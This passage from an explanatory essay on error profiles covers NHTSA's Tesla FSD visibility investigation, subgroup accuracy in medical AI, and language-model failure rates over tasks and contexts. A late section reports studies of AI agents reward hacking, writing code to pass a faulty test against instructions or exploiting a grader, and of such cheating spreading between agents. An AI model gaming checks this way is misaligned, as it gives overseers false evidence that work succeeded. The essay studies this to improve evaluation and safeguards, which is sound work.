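The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It added a *degradation detection system* to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver.

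NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD began in October 2024 with four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine by 18 March 2026, when the first stage closed, including one fatal crash. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also describes crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the degradation detection system, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

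Fog or glare kept the perception software from detecting the vehicle ahead, and the system meant to detect poor visibility also failed. Both are likely to fail together when they depend on the same cameras. Even a correct alert is of little use just before a crash, because drivers need time to take over.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an *engineering analysis*, which could provide the basis for a recall, as Transport Topics reported. NHTSA's opening document for this stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six more incidents for analysis. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for something close to an error profile. For clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, Tesla had to give the greatest distance at which the system detects an object, the greatest distance at which it can classify one, and the accuracy of its measurements of relative speed. The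 letter also asks:

- which conditions the system recognizes, and which it cannot;
- how much time passes between an obscured view, its recognition, the alert and the handover;
- how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust;
- whether changes that reduced false alarms led to more missed detections.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline for eight of the questions to 23 September, but not for the question about performance in each condition. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026.

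Nine crashes are good evidence that this kind of failure exists, but they aren't enough to calculate its rate. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels prevented a uniform search for similar crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a rate would also require the distance driven in poor visibility. In its letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility.

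The operational design domain is also in dispute. NHTSA asks Tesla to confirm or correct public statements including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla needs evidence that the system drives safely in fog and glare if the domain includes them, or that it detects them early enough to hand over control if it doesn't.

### Who chooses the groups

Different parties chose the groups and conditions in these cases. The FDA set the glucose ranges, a radiologist chose the fracture types, and NHTSA listed fog, smoke and glare after people had crashed in poor visibility. Under the FDA's draft guidance, the manufacturer is likely to make much of the choice, because it has to decide which groups are relevant.

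Whoever defines the patient groups can hide poor accuracy in one group by merging it with a group where the model does better. If a model detects the disease in 70% of one group of 100 diseased patients and 95% of another group of 900, the merged figure is 92.5%. Declaring the groups before the test makes this harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that a professional body could set reporting standards, which would take the choice away from individual manufacturers. They also warn that new treatments or diseases can make any list of groups obsolete.

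*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* notes that evaluators can test a subset only if the data identify its members. For example, if a hospital doesn't record which scanner took each image, evaluators can't later use those images to test a model's accuracy by scanner.

### What small groups can show

The hip-fracture test contained 643 fractures, of which 38 were subtle. The detector found about 34 of those 38, a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 97%. The test shows that the detector is worse on subtle fractures, but it included too few of them to measure precisely how much worse.

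Combining attributes shrinks the groups quickly. Suppose a test set has 200 patients with a disease, and the evaluator splits them by sex, four age bands and five scanner types. The 40 groups average five patients each. Even if the model detects the disease in all five patients in a group, the lower 95% confidence bound on its sensitivity for that group is only 55%.

Deliberate sampling helps where someone can create or seek out the rare condition. The FDA requires glucose studies to represent the sensor's whole measuring range, so a manufacturer can't rely on the few low readings that occur by chance. A car maker can test in artificial fog. But a study can't create more patients with a rare disease, so a regulator has to choose between waiting for data from several hospitals, accepting a weaker claim, and excluding the group from the approved use. Exclusion seems the most cautious choice,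 but it may leave those patients with no device.

### Regions that are not on the list

A serious objection to all these schemes is that passing in every listed region gives no evidence of accuracy in unlisted ones. This objection is weakest for the glucose limits, because every reading falls in one of the three ranges. But accuracy within each range is still averaged over everything else that affects the sensor. The FDA separately requires acceptable performance with foods, supplements and medications that could interfere, but the study will not have covered drugs that come onto the market after it.

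The objection is much stronger for images and roads, because nobody can list all the possible conditions. ISO 21448 accounts for this by treating unknown hazardous scenarios as a separate category, which testing should shrink but can't eliminate. In a post that NHTSA cites, Tesla argues that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare, because the company's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. With that mileage, some Tesla will probably meet almost every scenario eventually. But the mileage doesn't show that the software handles those scenarios well, and people drive many of those miles themselves.

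Random samples of ordinary use put an upper limit on how often failures occur in the unlisted regions. By the rule of three, 3,000 random trips without a failure put the overall failure rate below one in 1,000, so failures in all the unlisted regions together must also occur on fewer than one trip in 1,000. Regional tests can't provide this limit, so the two kinds of test are worth combining. But a condition that occurs on one trip in 10,000 and always causes a failure would still fall within the limit, and it would cause 100 failures a day in a fleet that makes a million trips a day.

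## Language models: error by task, difficulty and context

A language model accepts any text, so its developers have to decide what the state consists of before they can list its regions. A car maker can start its list with weather, light and type of road.

### What the state is

The state of a language model has two parts, the task and the context. The *task* is what someone has asked the model to do. It has a subject, a difficulty and a length, and it usually stays the same throughout a run. The *context* is all the text the model receives before it produces its next step, including instructions, documents, tool output, messages from other agents, and what the model has written so far. An agent that works in many steps adds to its context at each step, creating a feedback loop in which an error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

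Software can read a language model's context exactly, whereas it has to estimate a vehicle's position. But the model's error may depend most on whether an earlier answer in that context is wrong, and usually nobody knows this during the run. Text also has no natural coordinates like those that give the distance between two positions in a corridor. Two prompts that differ by one sentence may be almost equivalent or may lead to opposite behaviour.

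### The spread behind an average success rate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

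Doubling the length of a task lowers success by 11 percentage points, but the differences between kinds of task are larger. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models. The comparison is rough, because these figures cover a different period from the estimate for length and may include tasks of any length.

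The overall completion rate depends on the mix of tasks, just as estimator B's average error depended on where the test drives took place. If researchers gave the agents equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the agents would complete 52% of them. If 80% of the tasks were monitoring, they would complete 68%, although they would be no better at either kind. OpenAI similarly warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, which could affect its own trend.

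The rate also depends on what counts as success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's data from January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Counting only the tasks that agents finished alone would therefore cut the number of successes of this length by more than half.

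### Rating the demands of each question

A list of task types gives no prediction for a type that isn't on it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead describe every question by what it demands. Their work amounts to a proposal for the coordinates that tasks lack, and it has since appeared in *Nature*. It has four steps:

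1. Write a rubric for each of 18 demands, with levels from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention, or understanding what other people believe. Five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it contains.
2. Have a language model, GPT-4o, rate every question on every scale. The collection has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, so this took 289,944 ratings. The researchers checked the ratings against human judgement.
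3. Run the model under study on all the questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. To keep other demands from distorting the curve, the plot for level 3 of one demand includes only questions whose other demands are at level 3 or below.
4. Train a simple classifier, a random forest, to predict success on a question from its 18 ratings and a further rating of how hard it is to guess the answer.

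The scale for the amount of work helps distinguish a question with many easy steps from one with a single hard step, which a single difficulty score would not do. For example, a test writer can make a question harder by putting ten easy sums in it and requiring all ten answers to be right. The arithmetic is no more demanding, but there are ten chances to make a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues define a model's *ability* on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning therefore fails about half the questions at level 4. For safety, an engineer would want the level at which the model succeeds 99% of the time, which may be much lower if the curve of success against difficulty is shallow. The curve is steep for some scales, such as attention, but flatter for knowledge of the social sciences, where it also differs more between models.

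They tested the classifier on 15 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and several sizes of LLaMA. As with the chest X-rays, an AUC of 0.5 would mean guessing. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models:

| Questions to predict | AUC | Average error in predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
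| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

On familiar tasks, a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question did as well as the random forest, but it did worse on unfamiliar ones. It also took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model studied, against four seconds for the random forest. The ratings evidently contain information that carries over to new tasks. But an AUC of 0.75 means that, in a quarter of pairs made up of one question the model fails and one it answers correctly, the random forest gives the failed question the higher chance of success. Its performance on new benchmarks also dropped most for the reasoning models, which are the closest to those in use today. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for these models to fail.

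The 18 scales also define too many regions to calibrate each one separately. Six levels on each scale give about 100 trillion combinations, nearly all of which contain no questions. The predictions depend on the assumption that success changes in a regular way from one combination to the next.

### Whether easy questions are safe

A 2024 paper in *Nature* found evidence against the policy that assumption suggests, which is to let the model work alone wherever the demands are low. Larger models had improved on hard questions without becoming reliable even on easy ones, so there was no range of difficulty in which a user could stop checking their answers.

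Later models are much better on at least one kind of easy question. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words, then asked them to look up and add the numbers for a list of those words. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 makes about one error in every 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in every 540. At those rates, GPT-5 and Gemini would have nearly the same accuracy on ten-word lists.

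This is only one skill, and models have improved again since. OpenAI's figures for late 2026 are still a reason for caution, because an hour-long task of one kind may be riskier than a day-long task of another. A model with a low average error on easy questions can also have a rare type of easy question that it usually gets wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's work on hidden regions of overconfidence shows that the model's confidence may not reveal such a type.

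### Errors that stay in the context

Sinha and colleagues used the same sums to study the other half of the state. In this version, the model received one word per turn and had to add that word's number to a running total and state the new total. The researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

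Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were close to perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, more than half of its runs would have been free of mistakes for 68 turns.

Accuracy could have fallen over a run because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length does matter. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers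 call *self-conditioning*. Because they chose the errors themselves, the effect can't be due to some runs being harder than others.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, also became less accurate as errors were added to the history, though they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict the likely continuation of a text also trains it to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

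By contrast, Qwen3 models that reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, or because they were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely text.

For models without this training, deleting old turns helped most, and accuracy improved as the researchers kept fewer of them. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but an agent may need an instruction from hours earlier. Asking models to recheck their previous answers helped the Gemma3 models at first but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

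It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). In one run, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. They classified the failures by hand, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it. The experiment with rewritten histories is much stronger evidence that the effect exists than these percentages are of its size.

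### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step while its context is clean, and a 10% chance at each step after its first error. In 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

On average, 36.6 of the 100 steps come after the first error. (This average includes the runs without any error, which have no such steps.) The expected number of errors is therefore

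0.634 + 0.1 × 36.6 = 4.3

An agent with a constant 1% error rate would make an average of one error in 100 steps. A test that starts each step with a clean context finds the same 1% rate for an agent whose error rate is 1% only when its context is clean.

Testing whole tasks may not separate the two agents either. If one error is enough to fail a task, both agents complete a task of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, and what happens after the first error doesn't affect the score. The difference appears only when someone counts the later errors. These matter if each can do damage of its own, for example by deleting a file or sending a wrong payment.

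In the corridor, a controller limits the build-up of errors by steering the vehicle back to the centre line. For a language model, the equivalent is to remove errors from the context. If a perfect check removes all of them after every ten steps, the expected number of errors falls from 4.3 to 1.4.

### Failure over the length of a task

Researchers usually score long tasks only as success or failure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also records how long each task takes a person, and reports the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's *50% time horizon*. To convert this to a horizon for another success rate, one needs the *hazard*, the chance that the agent fails in the next minute of the task given that it has succeeded so far.

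Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and succeeds on a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. The rationale is that a longer task has more steps, any of which could end the attempt. One consequence is that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, so an agent with even odds on a one-hour task succeeds four times in five only on tasks of up to 19 minutes.

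Ord has since abandoned this hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton which found that the hazard falls over the course of a task. Hamilton's curves replace t/h in the formula with (t/h)^κ. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is smaller. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives the estimates as 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the choice makes a considerable difference:

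| κ | Longest task with 80% success | Success on a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 19 minutes | 25% |
| 0.9 | 17 minutes | 27% |
| 0.6 | 9 minutes | 35% |

A falling hazard is good news for long tasks and bad news for anyone who needs high reliability on short ones.

It also seems to contradict self-conditioning, which makes errors more likely as a run goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that success rates by task length can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because they combine that change with differences between tasks. Suppose an agent's half-life is 15 minutes on one kind of task and four hours on another, the two kinds are equally common, and the hazard is constant within each. Average success is 73% for 15-minute tasks, 45% for one-hour tasks and 25% for four-hour tasks. Anyone who fits a single curve to these averages would conclude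 that the agent loses 27% of its runs in the first 15 minutes, but only about 5% of the remaining runs every 15 minutes after the first hour, because the long tasks that succeed are nearly all of the easier kind.

The gap between monitoring training runs and writing serving code is wide, so some of the measured decline probably comes from differences between tasks. Running the same tasks many times would help test this, because if an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, its results vary because the tasks differ.

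A more direct approach records what happens at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for episodes of up to 20 steps, in which an agent can end the episode at any step by making a claim. It models the chance h of a claim at step t, given none so far, as

log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + Xβ

where αₜ is a baseline for that step, X describes the experimental conditions and β their effects. An engineer could use the same kind of model for errors, recorded throughout the run, and let X include whether the context already contains one. In the worked example, the first error multiplies the odds of an error at each later step by 11. This would give an error profile over contexts, though someone has to label the steps.

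### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents work in teams, the context also contains other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how this affects cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counts doing so as cheating.

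Working alone, 7% of agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' previous submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Once an accepted cheat appeared there, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
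|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% for gpt-5.6-luna with no cheat visible is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar difference in another experiment to one line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the tests they can see. Single agents given this line and an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents given an empty record without the line.

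Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so its rate of cheating in that situation is below 3.5% at 95% confidence. Reporting the fault is a form of abstention, and models differed widely in how readily they abstained under pressure.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Agents may copy a cheat because they treat its acceptance as permission, or because the record shows them a method that works, whatever its label. Both probably contribute, since adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, but most agents still cheated.

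Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after that and 30% three rounds later. Where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were cheating after three rounds. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so the cheating did not always last.

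Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. A less artificial case comes from Google DeepMind, which gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that one agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread within 27 minutes. The agents had been told not to cheat, but 14% did, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

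This weakens the common safeguard of running several agents and going with the majority. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time and work independently, at least two of them cheat on the same problem only 1.4% of the time. If the other two first see the accepted work of one agent, and copy or refrain at the rates Vaid found, the figure is 7.1%, about the same as for a single agent, so the two extra agents add no protection.

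### Which guarantees carry over

The methods that depend on physics do not carry over to language models. Reachability analysis requires a model of how the state changes, and nobody can model what a user will type next or what a web page will contain. The small-gain condition requires a limit on how fast the error grows with distance from familiar states. Such a limit seems implausible for text, since adding one line about an audit cuts cheating from 96% to 68%.

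The union bound doesn't depend on a system's physics, so it can be applied to language models. If the chance of an error is at most p at every step, in every context that can arise, then the chance of any error in n steps is at most np. For 100 steps, a limit of 0.01% per step gives 1% for the run, while a limit of 1% gives 100%, which guarantees nothing. It is hard to show that a limit holds in every context. Single-step tests with clean contexts don't show this, and for contexts as varied as real text, it is close to guaranteeing pointwise coverage, which finite data cannot do.

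Calibration by group avoids this if the engineer treats a whole run as one case, as Geng and colleagues do for vehicles. The agent then builds up its own context in every calibration run, so the results include the effect of any self-conditioning. For each kind of task, the engineer collects independent runs and counts the failures. If 21 of 100 monitoring tasks fail, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for such tasks is below about 29%. The engineer needs 29 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 10%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000.

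A failure rate from recorded runs predicts future failures only if future runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones. One reason to doubt this is that users choose the inputs. They may send harder tasks as their trust in the agent grows, and an attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it a thousand times. A failure rate of 1% averaged over ordinary users does not measure that attacker's success rate.

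Models also change unevenly across tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason improved logic and the understanding of other people's beliefs. Replacing a large older model with a small reasoning model could therefore improve results on one group of tasks and worsen them on another. Every group needs new calibration runs when the model changes, or when another agent whose messages it reads changes. At 3,000 runs per group, this soon becomes impractical for tasks that take hours and need an expert to grade them, so the error bounds claimed for long tasks will probably stay closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

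Abstention carries over best to language models, because it needs only an estimate of where the model fails. If handing a task to a person is 30% as bad as failing it, Chow's rule is to hand over any task with more than a 30% chance of failure. Under this rule, OpenAI's agents should keep the monitoring tasks, which they fail 21% of the time, and hand over the serving-code tasks, which they fail 75% of the time. For a task that belongs to no tested group, a predictor such as Zhou and colleagues' can estimate the chance of failure, with a wider margin for unfamiliar material.

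The context can also determine when an agent should abstain and hand over to a fallback. In the worked example, where the agent should stop once its chance of error exceeds 5%, it can continue until its first error and should then stop, provided something detects the error. The fallback can be a person or the same model with a fresh context, an option a car in fog doesn't have. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem if they stayed in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. A fresh start helps less if the new agent can still open the shared record that contains the cheat.
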